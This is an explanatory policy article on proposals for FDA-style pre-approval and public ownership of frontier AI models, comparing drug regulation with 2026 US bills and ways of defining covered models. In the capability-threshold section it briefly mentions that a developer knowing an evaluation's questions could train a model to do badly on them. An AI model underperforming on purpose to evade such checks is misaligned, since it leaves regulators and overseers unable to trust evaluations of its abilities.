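# Public Ownership and FDA-Style Pre-Approval of AI Models

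## What the two proposals are and where they came from

Pre-approval and public ownership are two proposals for moving decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from private companies to the public. Pre-approval would make it unlawful to release such a model until a public authority had examined and approved it. The usual template is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it. Public ownership covers any arrangement in which the state owns part or all of an AI developer, from a small shareholding to a publicly funded body that builds models itself (a public developer).

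The two proposals address different concerns. Supporters of pre-approval fear that a company racing its rivals will release a model that helps criminals hack a hospital's computers, or that does damage with no human directing it, and that nobody outside the company has the power to prevent the release. Supporters of public ownership object that a few executives and investors control a technology that affects everyone and collect the gains from it. A country could adopt either proposal without the other.

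### From training to release

A developer first pretrains a frontier model on an enormous body of text, code and images. Over weeks or months of computing, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that material well. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, human feedback and tasks with checkable answers, which shapes behavior such as following instructions and refusing certain requests. Along the way, company staff, sometimes with invited outside specialists, run evaluations, which are structured tests of the model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards.

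Developers usually start using a new model internally before they release it to anyone outside the company. Engineers write code with it and researchers use it to develop its successor, so it can cause an accident before release. Most of the leading American developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access, often to selected customers first. This lets them watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The alternative, called open weights, is to publish the parameters. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in the first days of December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, presented Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone may download, alter and run on their own machines. Amazon cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

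The company decides at each step, subject to the state laws and the June 2026 executive order that apply to parts of the process. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose its own waiting periods. In the week of Ergo's launch, Phillips also reported on an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on that model's successors.

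The owners are private too. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Founders, staff and investors hold most of Anthropic and much of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has a non-profit foundation at its head. Both firms were moving towards selling shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a blog essay that opposes state shareholdings, put the offerings in the trillions of dollars.

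### What pre-approval adds to weaker controls

Several milder arrangements are often called pre-approval too. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and wants to release it in April, but officials have doubts about it.

Under voluntary testing, the company may lend the model to a public testing body, and may release it in April whatever the testers find. Under registration, the company must tell an authority that the model exists and file certain information, and may then release it. A stop order lets an official who has grounds halt a model that otherwise needs no permission for release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, contains such a power. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes it as an "emergency order" by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's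 work on a model, including internal use, on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk".

A licence permits a developer to carry on an activity. The authority reviews the company's testing programme, security and record, and a company that keeps to the licence's conditions can release successive models without a new decision on each. Under pre-approval, the authority reviews each model, and the developer cannot release it until the authority approves it. If the authority is short of staff or cannot reach a decision, the model stays unreleased, even after its planned release date.

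With that last step, delay hurts the developer instead of the public. The burden of proof also moves from the official, who has to show danger to issue a stop order, to the company, which has to show that its model is safe enough to approve. Real schemes mix these instruments. A licence can require the developer to test every model before release, for example, and an approval system would need something like a stop order for models that turn out badly after approval. Every scheme also has to define its covered models, the ones to which the rule applies.

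### What ownership consists of

A share in a company carries two kinds of rights. Control rights give the holder a say in what the company does, through votes, board seats and vetoes. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to a portion of profits and gains in value. Lawyers can separate the two, and supporters of public ownership disagree mainly about which the state should hold.

If the government held 5 per cent of a $1 trillion developer in non-voting shares, it would have an asset worth $50 billion but no say over what the company trains or releases. A golden share is a small or symbolic holding that carries a veto over certain decisions. It could let the government block a sale to a foreign buyer, for example, but would earn it almost nothing. Nationalisation, in which the state takes a controlling or complete share of a private company, gives the state both a financial stake and control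 over the company's decisions.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes giving the public a financial stake in AI without government control. A ring-fenced public fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, would hold the stake. Its voting rights would be capped or suspended, and independent trustees would fill any board seats. The returns could fund public computing power or worker retraining, or go directly to citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with income derived from the state's oil. Alaska's fund is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns serve public purposes.

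Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, supports both proposals. In June 2026 he called for the public to own 50 per cent of the large AI companies, and Hale (2026), in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*, reported that the shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund. The Romanian news site HotNews.ro, drawing on reporting by Axios, gave Sanders's two reasons in *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. The first is that the models embody knowledge and creative work that millions of people produced over generations, so the public has a claim on the proceeds. The second is that a government holding half the shares could more easily restrain the companies when AI developed in harmful directions. The first reason supports only cash-flow rights, while the second depends on the shares carrying votes and the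 government using them.

### Early proposals, 2017 to 2023

The approval idea is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, sketched it in a March 2016 blog post and developed it in a law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017). He proposed that certain classes of algorithm should need a federal agency's approval before anyone could distribute or sell them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that measures were in place against harmful misuse.

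Tutt was thinking mainly of machine-learning systems in cars, hospitals, power grids and stock trading, whose makers could not fully predict or explain the systems' errors. He argued that lawsuits would come too slowly and that courts would struggle to assign blame. He suggested sorting algorithms into five types, from the fully deterministic "white box" at Type 0 to a system capable of improving itself at Type 4. Only the most opaque and dangerous would be regulated, and most would face no scrutiny. Approval could also come with limits. For example, an agency might require a self-driving system to match the safety per mile of a typical car driven in 2012, and might then allow it only on highways.

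The proposal has since been extended from products like the car in that example to frontier models. A car has one job and a long record of accidents to compare it with, but a frontier model has no single intended use, so the phrase "safe and effective for their intended use" needs a new meaning before it can apply. Tutt placed pre-market approval among the most aggressive options open to an agency, and listed standard-setting and compulsory disclosure as milder ones. He defended pre-market approval by citing the FDA's history, in which Congress widened the agency's powers after poisonings and birth defects. He advised acting on algorithms before a comparable disaster.

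Six years later, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, brought a related idea to Congress. His testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 centred on a call for licensing powerful models, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which argued that the plan wasn't ready. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, praised Altman to reporters as "night and day compared to other CEOs". The law firm Pillsbury noted that the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham had supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

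Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023, which Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) summarised. The framework would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers would need to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents as a condition of their licence. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

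By the definitions above, Altman and the two senators were proposing licences, and only Tutt was proposing pre-approval. The senators' framework required testing before deployment, but the new body would not rule on each model. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of 2023. He and Hawley moved closer to approval in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Secretary of Energy run an evaluation programme for the largest models. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported a fine of $1 million a day for developers that deploy without taking part. The headline called this approval, but requiring developers to take part in an evaluation is less strict than requiring them to pass it.

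### Why both ideas reached the mainstream in 2026

Part of the push came from the companies. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability, and that shared standards would keep cautious firms from losing ground to careless ones. Phillips, who reported the statement, quoted nothing on who would judge the demonstration, and little would change if companies judged their own. The principle is still close to the one behind drug approval, and it came from a firm that the rule would bind. Crowell & Moring also cite recent cyber breaches involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a reason for lawmakers' interest.

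Donald Trump's administration had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of itself. Kalash cites both as signs that wholly private AI was already ending. On the left, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defended government stakes in major companies for their civic benefits. By the autumn, Trump and the democratic socialist senator Bernie Sanders had both publicly supported the state holding shares in technology companies, although Sanders's bill for a fund of some $7 trillion went far beyond anything Trump had done.

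Public opinion moved as well. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) cites an October survey in which 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. In one exit poll, which Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Data centres also raised local grievances, such as electricity bills and land, so the answers do not isolate concern about AI. Hashim (2026), a sympathetic observer, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures closest to AI itself were about data centres, and 21 of those that passed were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). These figures show that voters want the government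 to do more about AI, but they do not measure support for pre-approval or public ownership.

### After the November midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. They hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control committees, hearings and subpoenas.

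Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republican votes even if they are united. Trump can also veto bills, as he reminded the public on X the day after the vote, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted.

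Forecasts for federal legislation differ. Hashim expected a law with "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models" to pass in the first months of 2027, reasoning that election defeat would weaken Trump's hold on his party and that AI companies would soften their opposition. The National Law Review thought comprehensive legislation might not pass before the 2028 election without a major AI incident. The vote count favours the second view, as do Democrats' disagreements about licensing and about a federal charter for AI firms like the one banks hold. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction, Lau and colleagues report.

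Many of the proposals with momentum also fall short of pre-approval. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. The business group Leadership Now Project wants the government to have authority to order a halt to the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Sanders went further in a Senate speech on 2 December, calling AI a national emergency and demanding a pause on advanced development. He plans to reintroduce his bill for a pause in 2027.

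Public ownership is further from becoming law than pre-approval. The National Law Review's list of what to expect from the new Congress includes taxes on AI and data centres but no government shareholding. Public ownership depends less on Congress, though, because a president can negotiate a stake with a willing company, as in the Intel deal.

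## How drug approval works

The FDA regulates drugs both before and after it decides whether to allow their sale. A company must go through the FDA before giving an experimental drug to volunteers, and the agency can act against a drug years after pharmacies begin stocking it. For example, a company might have a new pill that lowers blood pressure in rats and hope to sell it to Americans with heart disease.

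### Permission to test on people

The company begins by sending the FDA an Investigational New Drug application. It contains the company's animal results (including any signs of toxicity), manufacturing details, and a protocol, or written plan, for each human study. Reviewers then have 30 days to respond, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research. They can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application contains too little information about the risks.

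Holds are rare. Reviewers more often send comments, which the company may ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial can start. The company therefore doesn't need the FDA's explicit approval to begin a trial, but it does need it to sell the drug. The FDA's drug centre received more than 3,000 of these applications in 2025, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

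### Three phases of trials

Human testing normally runs through three phases, each with more people than the last. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose people tolerate, and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, and how to design the large trials | About 33% |
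| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits the patients it is meant for | 25 to 30% |

For the blood pressure pill, phase 1 might test rising doses on 40 healthy volunteers. Phase 3 might randomly assign 2,000 patients to the pill or a placebo, half to each, without the patients or their doctors knowing who has which. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the drug.

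Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore expect to discover some harms only after a drug is on sale.

### The standard of proof

To win approval under the federal drug statute, the company needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works, drawn from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the regulations' criteria for such a study: a clear protocol, a suitable control group, steps to limit bias in choosing and observing patients, a reliable measure of the outcome and a sound analysis.

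For decades the FDA took the plural "investigations" to mean two trials. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains. Use of this exception grew, and in 2020 more than half of 49 new medicines reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. In February 2026 the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default. The agency published draft guidance in June. The confirmatory evidence might come from trials of the same drug in a related disease, from other drugs in its class, or from records of how the disease progresses without treatment.

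Requiring a second trial screens out most of the useless drugs that pass the first. Under the usual threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, only 100 of which work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. If each drug had to pass one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones would get through, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. If each had to pass two, 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug would get through.

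There are fewer false successes when the drugs were more likely to work to begin with, and the FDA's draft guidance accounts for this. Arnold & Porter report that the agency may accept weaker statistical evidence where prior knowledge is strong, and may find the usual threshold too lenient where a drug had little chance of working. The change was contentious inside the agency. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, two FDA sources said nobody had consulted scientific staff on the press release, while Makary said staff supported the policy.

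### The application and the clock

After finishing its trials, the company files a New Drug Application. It must submit every study, including unfavourable ones and those from other countries, along with the proposed labelling. FDA's *Step 4* describes the review that follows. Reviewers can refuse to accept an incomplete file. If they accept it, a physician and a statistician examine the clinical data, a pharmacologist examines the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The team then makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. In difficult cases, the agency may convene an advisory committee of outside experts, which also hears from the public, before deciding.

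The FDA aims to decide within 10 months, or within 6 for a priority drug. For novel drugs, that period starts only when the agency formally files the application, about 60 days after receiving it. This is why the median time from receipt to approval in fiscal year 2025 was 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, as FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows. The agency can also postpone its target date. When the drug company Vertex sent new information near the end of the review of its kidney drug povetacicept, the FDA treated it as a "major amendment" and postponed the decision by three months, to February, according to BioSpace's *FDA names new temp leader, Summit rebounds from rejection*.

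These dates are goals, and a company whose date passes without a decision still may not sell the drug. The goals came from a 1992 deal in which Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews and the agency promised to work faster. Before then, decisions took an average of 21 to 29 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million.

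Of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2025, 44 met their goal dates and 39 were approved on the first attempt. These figures make the process look smoother than it is because they count only drugs that won approval. The centre also sent 19 refusal letters for 18 novel drugs. The letters, which the FDA began publishing in 2025, list the deficiencies, and a company can do more work and apply again. Companies can also shorten the wait through expedited programmes, and 33 of the 46 approved drugs used at least one. A new voucher scheme aims to cut reviews to one or two months for drugs favoured as national priorities.

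### The label, monitoring and withdrawal

The FDA approves a drug for specific uses. It agrees with the company on a label that states those uses, the dose, and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the company may not promote it for them and needs further approval to add a use to the label. Some manufacturing changes also need the FDA's approval in advance. The FDA received 1,667 requests for such changes in fiscal year 2025, compared with fewer than 200 original drug applications.

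Once the pill is on sale, the manufacturer must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA, usually within 15 days. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, so the agency sees only a fraction of the cases. The FDA can require further studies as a condition of approval, and since 2007 it has been able to order safety changes to a label.

If the drug proves too dangerous, the FDA can withdraw its approval after offering the company a hearing, though most companies stop selling the drug before that happens. The health secretary can also suspend a drug immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order against AI developers resembles this power, but unlike drug law, the Act does not require approval first.

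### Time, cost and the odds of success

MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, a medical reference for the public, puts laboratory and animal work at 2 to 6.5 years, the three phases of clinical trials at 1.5, 2 and 3.5 years, and the FDA's review at six months to a year. The total is roughly 10 to 14 years, and the review takes up at most a tenth of it. Nearly all the time goes into producing the evidence, although companies would do some of that research without any regulator.

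Estimates of the cost of developing a drug differ by a factor of two or more. In 2016, the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen used confidential data from 10 drug companies to estimate a cost of $2.6 billion per approved drug. About $1.4 billion of this was money spent, including on failed drugs, and the rest was the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. In 2020, Wouters, McKee and Luyten used public financial filings for 63 drugs to estimate a median cost of about $1 billion and a mean of $1.3 billion. Critics of the higher estimate object that outsiders cannot check the companies' data. The lower estimate relies heavily on smaller companies, whose accounts make it easier to trace spending to a particular drug.

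The odds of approval are also in dispute. Multiplying the FDA's three rates gives 6 or 7 approvals for every 100 drugs that enter human trials. *Clinical Trial Phases*, a page by the drug company AbbVie, gives success rates of about 58 per cent for phase 3 trials and about 90 per cent for the resulting applications. Using those figures in place of the FDA's last rate raises the total to about 12 in 100. The result depends on which drugs and years are counted. Cancer drugs, for example, fail more often than most.

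On either count, companies abandon most failed drugs themselves after disappointing trials, and the FDA refuses comparatively few. The FDA's power to refuse still shapes the whole process, because without it a company would have much less reason to run an expensive trial that might show its own drug to be unsafe or ineffective.

### How disasters built the system

The 1906 federal drug law in the United States covered false labels and adulteration but did not require companies to test new drugs before selling them. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, which its chemist had dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it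 did not.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The law required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had 60 days to object, with a possible extension, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. The system was therefore closer to a waiting period in which the FDA could block a drug than to pre-approval in today's sense.

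Its weakness showed with thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company launched in 1957 and that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. Few of them were American, largely because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept judging the US application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. But the American distributor had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and the law at the time barely regulated such trials.

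The 1962 amendments ended the automatic approval of drugs that the FDA had not objected to in time. They also gave the FDA control over human trials, required patients' consent and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's harm had nothing to do with its effectiveness as a sedative, but Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and worthless medicines since 1959, and the scandal gave his stalled bill the votes it needed. Tutt draws on this history when he advises regulating algorithms before a disaster. The same history also shows that rules passed after a disaster may address an older complaint.

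### Lighter routes for medical devices

The FDA requires only some products to go through its full approval process. Under a 1976 law, it sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The highest-risk devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval based on clinical evidence, much as drugs do.

Many medium-risk devices go through the 510(k) route, named after its section of the statute. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already lawfully on sale. The device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must raise no new questions of safety. Clinical trials are often unnecessary. The FDA then "clears" the device, a weaker finding than approval. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is modest,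 the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA reviews the device without comparing it to a predicate and creates a category that later products may cite.

Clearance by similarity is cheap and quick, but small differences can add up. Each new device may resemble the one before it, until the newest has little in common with any device tested on patients. In 2005, DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, won clearance this way for a metal-on-metal hip implant without a clinical trial of the implant. It recalled the product worldwide in 2010, after unusually many patients needed a second operation.

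Software raised a further difficulty because manufacturers keep changing it. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. It can then make those changes without a new application, but must go back to the agency for any others. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might let the company retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if accuracy stays above a set level.

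### Does approval pay for itself?

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients who would have benefited. Victims of a harmful drug can often be identified, while patients who died waiting for a good one usually cannot. Economists have long argued that this makes regulators too cautious.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, is the best-known attempt to weigh the gains and losses from the 1962 amendments. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and compared that with the number they did introduce. The annual number had fallen by more than half, and he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He also found little sign that doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before 1962. He concluded that, on balance, the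 amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. The decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and also occurred in countries that had not changed their laws, so other causes must explain part of it. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline but far from all of it. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. On the benefit side, expert panels reviewed the drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, and the FDA eventually judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective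 for their claimed uses. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's conclusion that waste had been slight.

Later research shifted from whether approval should exist to how fast it should work. In the early 1970s, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which many useful drugs reached British patients years before American ones. The lag has since reversed, and 32 of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 went to market in the United States first. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews after 1992 had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. These estimates support funding the reviewer well, but they provide little evidence about a world without approval, which nobody has been able to observe in a modern drug market.

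Reviewing drugs faster can lead to safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data behind the finding.

Drug approval can miss serious risks even when a company has run large trials. The FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published the next year, found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the label carried no prominent warning until 2002. The company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it about doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated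 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The evidence that settled whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks came from a trial Merck was running to see if the drug prevented colon polyps. FDA reviewers had seen the warning signs, but at the time the agency had to negotiate label changes with the company. Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA the power to order them.

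### What the drug system relies on

Drug approval works as well as it does because of conditions that no statute creates, and an AI scheme modeled on it can be tested against each of them. One condition is a stable product with a stated use. A pill sold in year ten has the same active ingredient as the pill in the trial, and reviewers weigh its risks against the purpose stated on its label. A developer can retrain an AI model monthly, and customers can put it to thousands of uses, so proposals for AI would have to specify what the authority has approved. They would also need a rule, like the change control plans for medical devices, for deciding which changes require a new decision.

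The FDA's control begins before the first volunteer takes a drug, and the number of people at risk grows only as evidence accumulates. An AI rule that applied only at public release would not cover the months before it, when a developer's own staff use the model.

Reviewers also need a test that the drug can fail. In a phase 3 trial, the company names the outcome in advance, the drug can miss the threshold for success, and reviewers can use decades of earlier trials to interpret the result. How much an approval would mean for a frontier model depends on whether anything comparable exists.

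Drug approval also depends on being able to withdraw a drug later, because trials miss some harms. When Merck stopped selling Vioxx, patients ran out of tablets within weeks. A developer cannot recall an AI model in this way once people have downloaded its weights.

Finally, the agency has to be able to do the work. The FDA is large and experienced but has proved fragile. It lost some 3,500 staff in early 2025, and at least 10 people held the top posts at its two main review units between then and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Its drug centre still approved drugs at close to its usual rate, and FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 novel approvals by 9 October 2026. A new AI authority would start without the staff, fee income or precedents that kept the FDA working.

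## Which models would need approval, and at what point

An approval law must define which models it covers and when developers need permission. Drug law settles both fairly easily, because a pill sold to treat a disease is a drug, and the company needs permission before the first sale. In 2026 Congress and the White House produced several competing definitions of covered AI models. Few of these definitions come from pre-approval schemes, but an approval law would probably borrow from them.

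### Computing power

The most common test is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's frontier AI law uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations.

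Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate how much computing a run will use before it starts. Officials can therefore apply a computing threshold without testing the model. The threshold works less well as training methods improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 might match one that took 2 × 10^26 in 2026, but it would fall below the threshold.

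The computing threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering models of the same ability. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that cheaper computing lets more developers cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are far behind the best. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models while missing a few efficient, dangerous ones.

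### Training cost

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Using the market price prevents a company that owns its chips from avoiding coverage by reporting a lower internal cost.

The compute and cost measures diverge as chips improve. Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful training operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, exceeding the Kill Switch Act's cost threshold. If a later chip did four times as much work for the same price, the same run would cost about $35 million and fall well below the threshold. A cost threshold therefore covers the developers who spend the most, regardless of what their models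 can do. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise the definitions every year, and the Secretary could broaden or narrow them.

### Company revenue and spending

Under the Kill Switch Act's second test, the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A June draft of the legislation that became the FRONTIER Act also used a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face its audits.

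A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms, but a model earns money only after release. Read literally, the Kill Switch Act would not cover a new model in its first months, unless officials treated it and its predecessors as one technology. That gap matters less in a law about shutting down widely used systems, but in an approval law it would exempt new models when the authority is supposed to examine them.

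The FRONTIER Act moved to a mix of revenue and spending, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies. Every developer in the table has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Public report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework, yearly audit, registration |
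| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Under the bill, a developer must pass both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a higher tier. Republican congressman Scott Franklin, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies" and leaving startups alone. But a laboratory that had spent $12 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were. Spending alone would better indicate who can build a frontier model, though it would still miss a small firm that had found a cheaper method.

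### Measured capability

Officials could instead test what a model can do. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer models still under development.

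This test comes closest to measuring the danger itself. It would cover a small, cheap model that could break into a bank but not an enormous one that couldn't. The order covers only hacking, however, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but expert in nerve agents. Tests for other dangers are starting to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging chemistry risks, in October through a partnership with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

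Secrecy causes a separate problem. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI*, objected that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Officials could publish the threshold and still hide the test questions, which they have good reason to do because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed to export controls, where the government publishes the encryption strength or chip performance that triggers review but keeps its assessment methods classified. She proposed a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability.

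A capability threshold does not shift with chip prices, but it covers more models every year, because this year's cheap models can often do what only the best could do two years earlier. An authority could respond by requiring approval for only the newest and strongest models. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, people familiar with the White House's plans told Politico that its vetting would do this, covering American developers' top products and exempting lower-cost software. Under this approach, a dangerous ability would go unexamined once it had become common.

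Capability tests need at least a partly finished model, and someone has to decide which models to test. A workable law would probably use computing power to decide which developers must submit models, then capability tests to decide which of those models need full review.

### Intended use

Tutt's 2017 proposal would judge an algorithm against its intended use, as drug law does. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This approach suits products with a single use, including those too small to meet any computing threshold. It also stays relevant as technology changes, because errors in hospitals and power grids will still be dangerous.

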